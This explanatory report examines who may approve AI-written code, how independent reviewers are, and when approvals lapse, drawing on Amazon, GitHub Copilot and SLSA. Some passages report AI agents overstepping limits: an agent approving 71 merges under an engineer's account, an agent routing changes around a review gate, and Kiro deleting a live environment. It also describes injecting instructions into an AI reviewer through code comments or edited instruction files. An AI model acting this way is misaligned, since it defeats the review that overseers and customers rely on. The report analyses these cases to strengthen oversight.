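# Certifying AI-written code before deployment: who may approve it, how independent the reviewer must be, and when approval is withdrawn

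## What a review gate certifies

A review gate is a checkpoint that a software change must pass before it joins a product's shared code or reaches its users. Software companies used such gates long before AI models could program. An engineer wrote a change, and it was added to the shared code only after a colleague had read it and automatic tests had run. An approval is a reviewer's recorded statement that one particular version of a change may proceed. Once other people rely on that statement without repeating the review, it serves as a certificate, and they have reason to ask who issued it, exactly what it covers, and whether it still holds.

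Coding agents, AI models that write, test and submit code through software tools with little or no step-by-step direction, have put the arrangement under strain. On 22 April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved the result. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, which reports the figure, adds that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI generated more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic (2026) reports that its daily merges rose from about 2,500 that month to over 30,000 in September. Both companies sell AI coding tools and are counting their own output, so the figures deserve some caution, but the upward trend is hardly in doubt.

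In the developer survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. More changes also mean more failures, even if each change is as good as before. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, an account by the monitoring software company Honeycomb, reports that incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

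### From pull request to release

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company sells bookkeeping software, and customers with more than a hundred invoices complain that the download page leaves some out. An engineer gives the complaint to a coding agent, which finds the faulty database query, rewrites eleven lines and adds a test with 250 invoices.

The agent changes the code on a branch, which is a side copy. Each time the agent saves its work, the version-control system computes a hash, a fingerprint of the contents that changes if even one character does. A hash therefore identifies one exact version of the code, called a revision. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared main branch. The pull request shows the changed lines next to a description, also written by the agent.

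Opening the pull request starts the required checks, which are automated tests that must pass before anyone can merge. The checks pass, and a reviewer reads the eleven lines and asks for a clearer error message. The reviewer may be an engineer or an AI reviewer, a model that examines changes and comments on, blocks or approves them. The agent pushes a second revision with a new hash, the checks run again, and the reviewer approves the second revision.

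Merging adds the approved change to the main branch, but colleagues merged other work while the pull request was open, so nobody has tested their code in combination with the agent's. A team can require the branch to take in the latest state of main first, which produces another revision and another round of checks. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a pull request of 922 changed lines that went this way at the London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. A script brought the branch up to date, that final revision received an approval and passed the required check, and the merge followed 0.7 minutes later.

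Customers are still running the old software at this point. The company now builds a new version and releases it in stages, perhaps to its own employees first, then to one customer in a hundred, then to everyone, and watches the error counts at each stage. Anthropic releases features of its coding agent, Claude Code, to its employees first, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who interviewed the team behind it. A company can also put a second gate before the release. At Manji's startup, a release to production needs its own approved pull request.

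### The parts of an approval

A complete approval has six parts. For the invoice fix they might look like this:

| Part | Approval of the invoice fix |
|---|---|
| Revision | The hash of the second version, with the clearer error message |
| Claim | The query returns all of a customer's invoices and nobody else's |
| Evidence | The test run on that hash, and the reviewer's reading of the eleven lines |
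| Issuer | The engineer or AI reviewer whose approval the gate accepts |
| Scope | Merge into main and release to employees, but not yet to customers |
| Validity | Until the branch changes, or for seven days at most |

An approval on GitHub, where many teams keep their code, records only an account, a revision, a state and a time, as Manji points out. Anything else a reader infers from the approval must come from another source or from the reader's own assumptions.

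Platforms handle the revision best. If approval weren't tied to a specific revision, an author could get a harmless version approved and then push a different one. Manji's startup set GitHub to dismiss approvals whenever new commits (saved changes) arrived. Its merge script also specified the exact revision it had verified, to guard against changes pushed after the check.

The weakest part of an approval is its claim about what was checked. A bare "approved" omits this, and reviewers look for different things. Of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% compared agent-written code with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 53% concentrated on understanding the approach. Suppose the agent's new query drops the condition that limits results to the logged-in customer, so it returns every invoice. A reviewer who only wanted to know whether all 250 invoices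 come back would honestly approve it, and a security officer would be wrong to assume that the approval covers privacy.

The evidence for an approval can be false or arrive too late. One of the startup's merge scripts recorded failed checks as passing. The startup also tested row-level security, the database rules that control which rows each user may see, but only after the merge, so the result was not available at approval. A test of that kind might have caught the invoice query.

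The account name on an approval is weak proof of who decided to approve. Excluding automated dependency updates, there were 263 merges into the startup's main branch from 3 to 16 October 2026. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by him.

Clients can misunderstand which changes a review gate covers. On 14 October, an agent took less than a minute to collapse a chain of dependent pull requests through working branches that the gate did not cover. By Manji's definition, this broke no rule, because the rule applied only to merges into the main and production branches. But a client who had heard that "every change is reviewed" would have assumed that the gate covered more.

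Validity is easy to forget because an old approval looks the same as a fresh one. If the invoice fix waits three weeks while a colleague reorganises how the product stores customer accounts, the hash and test results stay the same, but the reviewer's reasoning about the query may no longer hold. Dismissing approvals on new commits does not help, because the agent's branch has no new commits. An expiry date does help, and so does a rule that the branch must be updated with the latest changes from main, provided that somebody looks again at the result.

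Most review gates for code are internal controls and do not produce certification in the legal sense, where a statute settles who may certify and what follows from a false certificate. The company writes the rule, picks the reviewers and can switch the gate off, as administrators at Manji's startup did for individual merges in late September. Outside audits only partly change this. The startup was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a service company's controls. Its criterion on change management calls for an organisation to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but does not prescribe review by a second person. An auditor who finds the criterion met is vouching for a procedure, and nobody outside the company has vouched for the invoice query.

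### What makes a reviewer independent

The value of an approval depends heavily on how free the reviewer is of the author's errors, orders and interests. Engineers of critical systems developed terms for this decades ago as part of independent verification and validation, in which people other than the developers check that software matches its specification and does its job. The standard reference is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2005), an edition since replaced by IEEE (2025), defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. NASA's *SWE-223*, a page of the agency's software handbook, uses the same three.

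Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. A human reviewer of the invoice fix has it if she worked out from the customers' complaints what the query should return before reading the agent's description. An AI reviewer has some of it if it starts from the complaint and the code, without the author's conversation or summary, and more if it is also a different model. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) advises separating generation from verification because code and tests produced in the same model context may share errors. For example, an agent that didn't account for other customers when it wrote the invoice query is likely to write a test with only one customer in it.

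The standard's rule on shared tools also carries over fairly well to AI reviewers. Reviewers may use the same compilers and simulators as the developers where separate ones would cost too much, but they must test those tools to make sure a shared flaw does not hide errors in the software. For an AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code, the equivalent test would be to plant known faults in that model's code and count how many the reviewer finds.

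Reviewers have managerial independence when they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings to developers and management at the same time, without needing the developers' consent. A security engineer who reports to the head of security and can block a merge that the product manager wants comes close. For AI reviewers, managerial independence depends on who writes their instructions and sets the rule for blocking a merge. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on a change, checks it against a company-wide engineering rulebook, and lets the system block merges. If an agent starts its own reviewer and writes the reviewer's instructions, that reviewer has no managerial independence.

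Financial independence, the kind that software teams discuss least, requires that someone outside the development organisation control the review budget, so that nobody can cut it when a deadline nears. A reviewer can lack financial independence even where the reporting lines are sound. When a committee examined the Space Shuttle's software for the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* in 1993, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle program, but the program still provided part of the office's money for the review work. An AI reviewer's budget is computing time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of review agents that is more thorough and more expensive than the company's earlier tool. If the product team pays for the review and can switch to the cheaper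 tool in a busy month, the reviewer is financially dependent on the people it checks.

A colleague's review of a pull request offers limited independence by these measures. IEEE rates review inside the developing company as conditionally independent at best on all three parameters, because the reviewers may share the assumptions that hid the error from the developers, feel pressure from their peers and depend on the developers' budget. The standard associates full independence with software whose failure could cause deaths or serious social or financial loss. Greater separation can also delay feedback. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a review team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. Internal review is probably a sensible compromise for an eleven-line fix, provided nobody describes it as more independent than it is.

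All of this assumes that the author and reviewer are different parties. With coding agents, a gate must enforce as a separate condition that no actor holds both roles. Comparing account names is not enough, because one agent may have access to two accounts, and a person and several agents may share one. The agents at Manji's startup had no GitHub identities of their own. A gate can enforce this separation only if each agent has its own credentials and the authoring agent cannot access any credential that the gate accepts for approval.

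### Revocation, revert and rollback

Suppose the invoice fix has reached every customer, and one of them reports seeing a stranger's invoices. The quickest remedy is a rollback, which returns the running systems to the earlier version. This stops the leak, but the faulty query is still in the main branch, so the next release will bring the leak back. Someone has to remove the query with a revert, a new change that undoes the earlier one in the shared code. A revert is a pull request like any other and can contain mistakes, so it should also pass the gate.

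Once an approval is revoked, nobody may rely on it. Before a merge, revocation is enough to stop the change. After a merge, it doesn't change the running software, but it still matters to anyone about to reuse the approved revision, such as a second team that wants the same query in another product.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment in which the web-hosting company let changes skip human review if a classifier rated them low-risk. None of the 671 changes that skipped review was later reverted, compared with 2 of 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Deployment rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and the only one tied to an incident involved a change that the classifier had rated high-risk and a human had approved. This is decent evidence that review added little for Vercel's low-risk changes, although zero reverts in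 671 changes is still compatible with a true revert rate of about 0.6%. Revert counts also miss faults until somebody notices them, so a query could expose invoices for two months without being counted.

Reverting a change also does not repair the damage it has already done. Version control does not store the customers' data, so if the agent's change had deleted a column of the database, reverting it would bring back an empty column. The contents would have to come from a backup, which would lack whatever customers had entered since it was made. Leaked data is worse, because no backup can help once strangers have seen a customer's invoice. Anthropic met this problem when the source code of Claude Code leaked. According to Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, a summary of an interview with the product's head, Cat Wu, a person working with Claude had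 written the change responsible, and it got past two layers of human review. A corrected release can stop further downloads, but it cannot remove the copies that people already have.

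## Amazon: sign-off by senior engineers, and what human review can catch

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, check their accounts or see prices, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. The retail business had four high-severity incidents that week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

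Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the infrastructure behind Amazon's retail site, told employees that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. He also asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that they could normally skip. In a briefing note for the meeting, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw the note and Treadwell's email, and SoylentNews carries a copy of its story. Amazon already had ordinary code review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that the separate approval for AI output was new.

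### What Amazon disputes

Amazon replied in a blog post on 11 March, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) counts as its second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents, that they involved its cloud division, AWS, and that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It accepts that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But it calls the cause unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

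The two accounts of the incidents are easier to reconcile than they appear. Amazon's reply was about AI-written code in the outages of about a week. The briefing note covered AI-assisted changes, a wider category that would include acting on a chatbot's bad advice, and described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Roytburg, again citing the Financial Times, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

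Accounts of the rule conflict, and a second set of reports may partly explain why. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most critical systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. That requirement depends on which system is being changed, whether or not AI helped, so Amazon could impose it and still truthfully deny having a special requirement for engineers who use AI.

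Nobody outside Amazon knows for certain whether a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes applies there today. Amazon denies having introduced one, and a 90-day reset that began around the time of the outages would have ended by the summer unless Amazon extended it. The company's latest guidance is a memo published on 27 October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Amazon's senior engineers decided to define the developer's job by its outcomes, because any definition of good AI practice written now "will likely look antiquated by this time next year". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a fixed approval rule for AI-assisted work, though it doesn't exclude one.

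### Seniority, AI assistance and a shared employer

The rule as reported is still worth examining because many managers would probably choose it first. It uses rank to decide who may approve a change. An experienced engineer has seen more systems fail and can refuse a junior colleague's change more easily than a peer could. But engineers keep their rank even when they review systems they don't know well. A senior engineer from the payments team may know less about the pricing service than a junior engineer who has worked on it for two years.

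Some evidence supports choosing the approver by familiarity with the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared open-source developers by how much of a project's code they owned. AI-assisted pull requests from developers with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the pattern was reversed for purely human work. Developers who owned none of the code submitted 67.5% of the AI-assisted pull requests. The lighter review may be harmless, since many of these changes addressed easy problems. Still, if newcomers to a codebase are getting the lightest review, the natural remedy is approval by someone who owns the affected code, whatever their seniority.

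Using AI assistance as the trigger for senior review is harder to defend. A gate cannot detect that an engineer asked a chatbot for advice, so it relies on engineers to say so, and those who expect to wait two days for a senior colleague have a reason not to. In the one incident where Amazon admits a role for AI, the tool supplied advice and no code, so nothing in the change would have revealed its part. The trigger also becomes less selective as AI use spreads. At a company like Google, where AI generates three quarters of new code, the rule would require senior review of nearly everything that junior engineers do.

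It is also unclear whether AI assistance picks out the riskier changes. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but gave The Register no data to support this. Complexity may be a better warning sign. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. That favours a review trigger based on the risk and difficulty of a change, an approach Anthropic and Cloudflare have taken with their AI reviewers.

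An AWS incident in December 2025 shows another limit of code sign-off. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator used by customers. Amazon called this an extremely limited event that affected one service in parts of mainland China. The relevant approval was the permission the engineers had given the tool. Senior sign-off on code would have helped only if the deletion had also required it.

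By IEEE's measures, a senior engineer can be technically independent, but she has little managerial or financial independence. The same leadership sets the author's deadline and the reviewer's workload, and every hour of review takes time from her other projects. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025, according to Financial Times figures in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left them with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages. Either way, sending every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer to a smaller group of seniors makes the seniors' time scarce.

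### What happens to human review when output doubles

The best evidence on reviewer overload comes from another company, a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes internal records the firm provided, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

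Developers adopted the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI, at the usage levels of April 2026, multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The raw average roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer.

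The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. By the end, the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
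| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. One would expect this from people with a fixed amount of attention and a growing queue. Reviewers can also satisfy a rule that requires a signature on every change by approving without comments.

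Whether the code got worse is less clear. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These measures show no sudden collapse in quality, but the researchers warn that they miss latent defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Safer changes may also have been more likely to be labelled as AI-written. The review figures are company-wide trends without the comparison group that supports the estimate for output, so they cannot prove that AI adoption caused the decline in human review. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a security researcher at the software security company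 Checkmarx, suggests that the cause is pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster.

Public code on GitHub shows even less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had only AI reviewers. People visibly took part in reviewing 15.9%.

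In repositories that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took a visible part in 30.1% of the former and 30.8% of the latter, which suggests that they do not neglect code because an AI wrote it. However, they took part in different ways. Among reviewed pull requests, people reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones without AI help, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work. Such instructions count as human participation in the statistics, though they may involve no judgment of the code.

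Duma and colleagues also treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell a silent approval from no review. By the same rule, the firm that He and colleagues studied would have a human review rate of about 21% in April 2026 instead of 68%. Which figure is fairer depends on how many silent approvals come from careful readers who found nothing to add and how many from people clearing a queue, but the two kinds of approval look the same.

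Reviewers are also commenting less on code that shows no trace of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Some of the unmarked work surely involved AI as well. The volume of AI-written changes may also be taking up attention that human-written changes would otherwise have received. If so, a rule that covers only AI-assisted work would leave part of the decline in review unaddressed.

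### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these records suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each of them matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

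The respondents also accepted different evidence for AI-written changes. 55% would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes, and they relied less on test coverage. That makes sense when an agent has written both the code and its tests. For the invoice fix, reasoning through the cases would mean working out what the query returns for a customer with no invoices, or for two customers with the same name, before looking at whether the agent's test passes. More respondents also said they would run the code themselves, or rewrite part of the logic to see whether they got the same result.

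All of this takes time, so reviewers want some assurance before they begin. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that they want a change of limited size, a reason for it that fits the project, validation beyond the automatic checks, an author who answers questions, and somebody who will own the code after the merge. The paper calls the lack of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the missing work. It apparently draws on the same 239 respondents, so the two count as one survey. That survey measured intentions, and people who say they would block a doubtful change may still approve it without comment when they are tired.

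A senior sign-off rule should also place duties on the junior engineer who requested the code. Before a senior engineer reviews the change, the junior engineer could be required to explain it, test it outside the agent's own test suite and agree to maintain it. Without such conditions, the rule shifts the work of understanding AI-written code to the senior engineer, who has the least time for it.

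### The case for ending mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks human sign-off is a dead end. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he argues from existing research that agents can serve every accepted purpose of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He thinks human review of agent-written code gives only an appearance of assurance. Subtle errors are hard to see in a long, plausible change, so people approve it because the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write code faster. Developers at large organisations, he says, spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that time gets harder to justify as agents miss fewer defects. He would have an independent agent review most changes and call in a person when it is uncertain or when a change crosses a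 set risk threshold.

The records from He and colleagues support his account of rubber-stamping quite well, but they give less support to his claim that agents are ready to take over. The benchmark he relies on most, SWE-bench, measures whether an agent can fix a reported problem so that the project's tests pass. A reviewer needs a different skill, which is noticing what the tests leave out. For review itself, he cites studies in which models wrote comments comparable to those of trained reviewers, but the quality of comments on the flaws a model found does not show how many it missed.

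Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of error it tends to write. He therefore proposes several reviewers built on different models, with approval only when they agree, and specialised models for security. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment, and that no complete defence exists. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, with a named person responsible for the result where the law requires one.

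The best reply to Monperrus begins with accountability, because somebody has to explain a failure to customers and put it right, and an AI reviewer cannot take on that duty. Rahman and colleagues cite interviews by Alami and colleagues in which developers said peer review turns one person's responsibility into a shared one, a process that an AI reviewer disrupts. Monperrus answers that companies can govern agent review like any other automatic check. He has a point, since accountability requires a named owner but does not obviously require a person to read every line. However, a senior engineer who approved forty changes without reading them can be blamed for the one that failed but may be no better able than anyone else to explain it.

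Reviewers also need to know the system. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and summaries at merge time, and he would protect architecture through design documents and separate reviews. But documents can be out of date, as Amazon's wiki was. An AI reviewer that consulted the same page would probably have confirmed the bad advice, whereas an engineer who had worked on the system recently might have known the page was stale. Engineers gain this knowledge partly by reading colleagues' changes week after week. If they stop, fewer of them will be able to tell when the documents are wrong, and an explanation on request helps only those who know what to ask. Monperrus admits that informal exchange would suffer and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, which would take up some of the hours he hopes to save.

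Some facts also can't be learned by reading the code. For example, whether the bookkeeping program should include cancelled invoices in the download depends on what the customers' accountants need. Monperrus already leaves people in charge where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, so the disagreement is about how many changes depend on such requirements. He treats them as a small remainder. Nobody seems to have measured how many there are, and they may often include ordinary bug fixes in business software.

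This last argument favours human reviewers only when they know more about the context than an agent does, however. A person who reads only the changed lines knows no more about the accountants than an agent does, and an agent with access to the customers' complaints may know more. Likewise, the useful check in Amazon's incident was to compare the wiki's advice with the live system before acting on it. A senior engineer could have done that, and perhaps an agent with permission to inspect the system could have too. Either would probably have missed the error if they had only reread the proposed change.

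## GitHub and SLSA: rules for whose approval counts and when it lapses

A company that wants a senior engineer, a code owner or an AI reviewer to approve each change needs software that blocks the merge when the right approval is missing. On GitHub, administrators do this with a ruleset, which is a list of conditions attached to particular branches. The conditions determine whose approval counts, for which files, and what cancels it. Most of them are optional, so two companies that both "require review on GitHub" may enforce very different rules.

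### Whose approval counts

On GitHub, an administrator can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission, the right to change the code in the repository. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a ruleset can also require a pull request without requiring any approval, so a company whose changes all go through pull requests may not have reviewed any of them. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

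The ban on self-approval applies only to the account that opened the pull request. Suppose a colleague pushes three lines to the invoice branch and then approves the whole change. She did not open the pull request, so her approval counts, although nobody else has read her three lines. An administrator can prevent this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. This setting is especially useful with coding agents, because an engineer may finish an agent's work by hand and then approve the result.

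Administrators can also choose approvers who know the code. A CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of a repository to people or teams, and a ruleset can require an owner's approval for any change to their part. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. Since February 2026, administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from specific teams. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. A rule can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. If it requires zero, the team is only notified, so a security team's name on a pull request doesn't prove that anyone on the team approved it.

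A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the review, which could include a coding agent or the code's author. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced in July that administrators can now limit dismissal to chosen users, teams and apps. A company that gives its agents write permission has good reason to set this limit and exclude the agents.

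Test results need similar protection because any person or program with write permission can mark a required check as passed, unless the administrator has tied the check to one app. Administrators can also let named people, teams and apps bypass a ruleset altogether, so anyone relying on a company's approvals should ask who is on the bypass list.

### What cancels an approval

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff, the set of changed lines. If an administrator has set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals, a later change to the diff cancels the approval. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, recommends this setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, partly to stop attackers from adding dangerous code just before the merge.

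Dismissing old approvals can be tedious on a large pull request with many reviewers, because they must all approve again after every small correction. As a compromise, GitHub suggests keeping the old approvals and requiring only that someone other than the last pusher approve the latest version. But it calls dismissal safer where a company worries that someone might slip unapproved code into an approved pull request. Dismissal is probably better for agent-written code too, because an agent can rewrite half of a change in response to one comment, and a last-minute approver may read only the newest lines.

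Neither setting puts a time limit on an approval, and GitHub lists no other rule that does, so a three-week-old approval of the invoice fix could still count. A company can work around this by combining two settings. Strict required checks make the author bring the branch up to date with main before merging. If stale dismissal is also on, that update cancels the approval when it alters the diff or brings in new changes from main, and someone then has to approve the combined code.

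GitHub applies all these rules to accounts and cannot tell who is operating one, as the agents' approvals at Manji's startup showed.

### Copilot as an approver

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators allow Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to give a required approval on a pull request. Copilot's reviews had previously been only advisory. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment does not count towards the required approvals. If administrators have turned approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approving review that does count. GitHub still listed the feature as a public preview in late October.

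Copilot's approvals are off by default. Administrators of an enterprise account, which covers several organisations, can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. Organisation administrators can switch them on or off for all repositories, allow them only in selected ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also restrict them by file path. The bookkeeping company could accept Copilot's approval for changes to its help pages and still require a person to approve changes to database queries.

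New commits cancel Copilot's approval. GitHub says the same happens to a human reviewer's approval, but that depends on the stale-approval setting, which the guides to Copilot don't mention. Copilot automatically reviews the new version only if an administrator or the author has configured it to review every push. Otherwise, GitHub says, someone has to request another review.

Copilot has a serious weakness as an independent reviewer because it reads the repository's custom instructions from the branch under review, not from main. GitHub designed it this way so that teams could test new instructions before merging them, but this also lets an author rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as the code. The agent working on the invoice fix could write in those instructions that another part of the program controls access to customer data, and Copilot might then overlook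 the missing condition in the query. A company can guard against this by requiring a human team's approval for any pull request that changes the instruction files.

Authors can also influence how thorough Copilot's review is, because whoever requests it can choose between two levels of effort, overriding the repository's default. GitHub estimates that a "Lite" review costs between $0.05 and $1 and a "Balanced" one between $0.25 and $5. By default, it charges automatic reviews to the author's allowance. An author short of credit therefore has a reason to choose the cheaper review, which is the kind of financial dependence that IEEE's standard tries to exclude. Copilot's overview comment does show which level it used.

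Copilot does not review dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside software that a program uses. If an agent fixed the invoice query and also switched to a different outside library, Copilot would review the query but not the new library's entry in the dependency file. GitHub sensibly advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, but a repository that requires one approval and counts Copilot's approval no longer enforces human review.

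### When Copilot wrote the code

Copilot also works as a coding agent that takes on a task and opens its own pull request. GitHub extended Copilot's full review to this agent's pull requests five days before it introduced approvals. It is unclear whether Copilot may also approve them, since neither the September announcement nor GitHub's two main guides to Copilot review permit or forbid it. Copilot reviews under a separate account name, so the ban on self-approval may not apply.

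In repositories that require approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* requires another reviewer to approve the pull request. The rule was stricter in mid-2025, when the person who assigned the task could not approve the pull request at all, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. In effect GitHub treats that person as a co-author, which is reasonable because an engineer who described the invoice problem badly is likely to accept a fix for the problem as she described it.

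However, GitHub does not specify that the other reviewer must be human. If Copilot's approval counts here, an engineer could have Copilot write and approve a fix, then merge it without any human approval that counts. Copilot could also make the corrections, because a "Fix with Copilot" button passes the reviewer's comments to the coding agent, which can add its changes to the same pull request.

Such a review would have limited technical independence. The agent and the reviewer share the repository's connections to outside tools, and by default they use the same setup file for their working environments. GitHub chooses the reviewer's models and does not let customers change them, so a customer cannot ensure that the reviewer uses a different model from the agent. Until GitHub clarifies the rule, a cautious company could require approval from a team of people for every file, so that only approvals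 from that team's members would satisfy the requirement.

An auditor shouldn't mistake a click on "Approve and run workflows" in a Copilot pull request for approval of the code. By default, a person must click this button before automated jobs, including tests, can run on Copilot's code, because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can switch off this requirement to get test results faster, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains.

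### SLSA's two trusted persons

GitHub's customers can decide whether an AI reviewer's approval is enough. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard for protecting software from tampering, gives them less freedom. It has four levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 a reliable history of changes, and level 3 continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. At level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch, either the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

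SLSA's *Source*, in version 1.2 as it stood in May 2026, defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An AI reviewer therefore cannot be one of the two trusted persons. If a coding agent uploads the invoice fix, the agent doesn't count either, so two people have to review it, one of whom can be the engineer who requested the fix.

The table compares this with GitHub's rules for a repository that requires one approval. It assumes that Copilot uploads its own code and that administrators have switched on Copilot's approvals.

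| Who wrote and approved the change | GitHub's requirement | SLSA's two-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer wrote it, colleague approved | Met | Met |
| Engineer wrote it, Copilot approved | Met | Not met |
| Copilot wrote it for an engineer, only she approved | Not met | Not met |
| Copilot wrote it for an engineer, only a colleague approved | Met | Not met |
| Copilot wrote it for an engineer, she and a colleague approved | Met | Met |
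| Copilot wrote it, only Copilot approved | Unclear | Not met |

SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", a program that the organisation has authorised to act in defined contexts. The organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a policy, for instance by letting it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. An earlier SLSA working draft described a trusted robot as able to "propose and/or approve changes", but the current definition does not mention approval.

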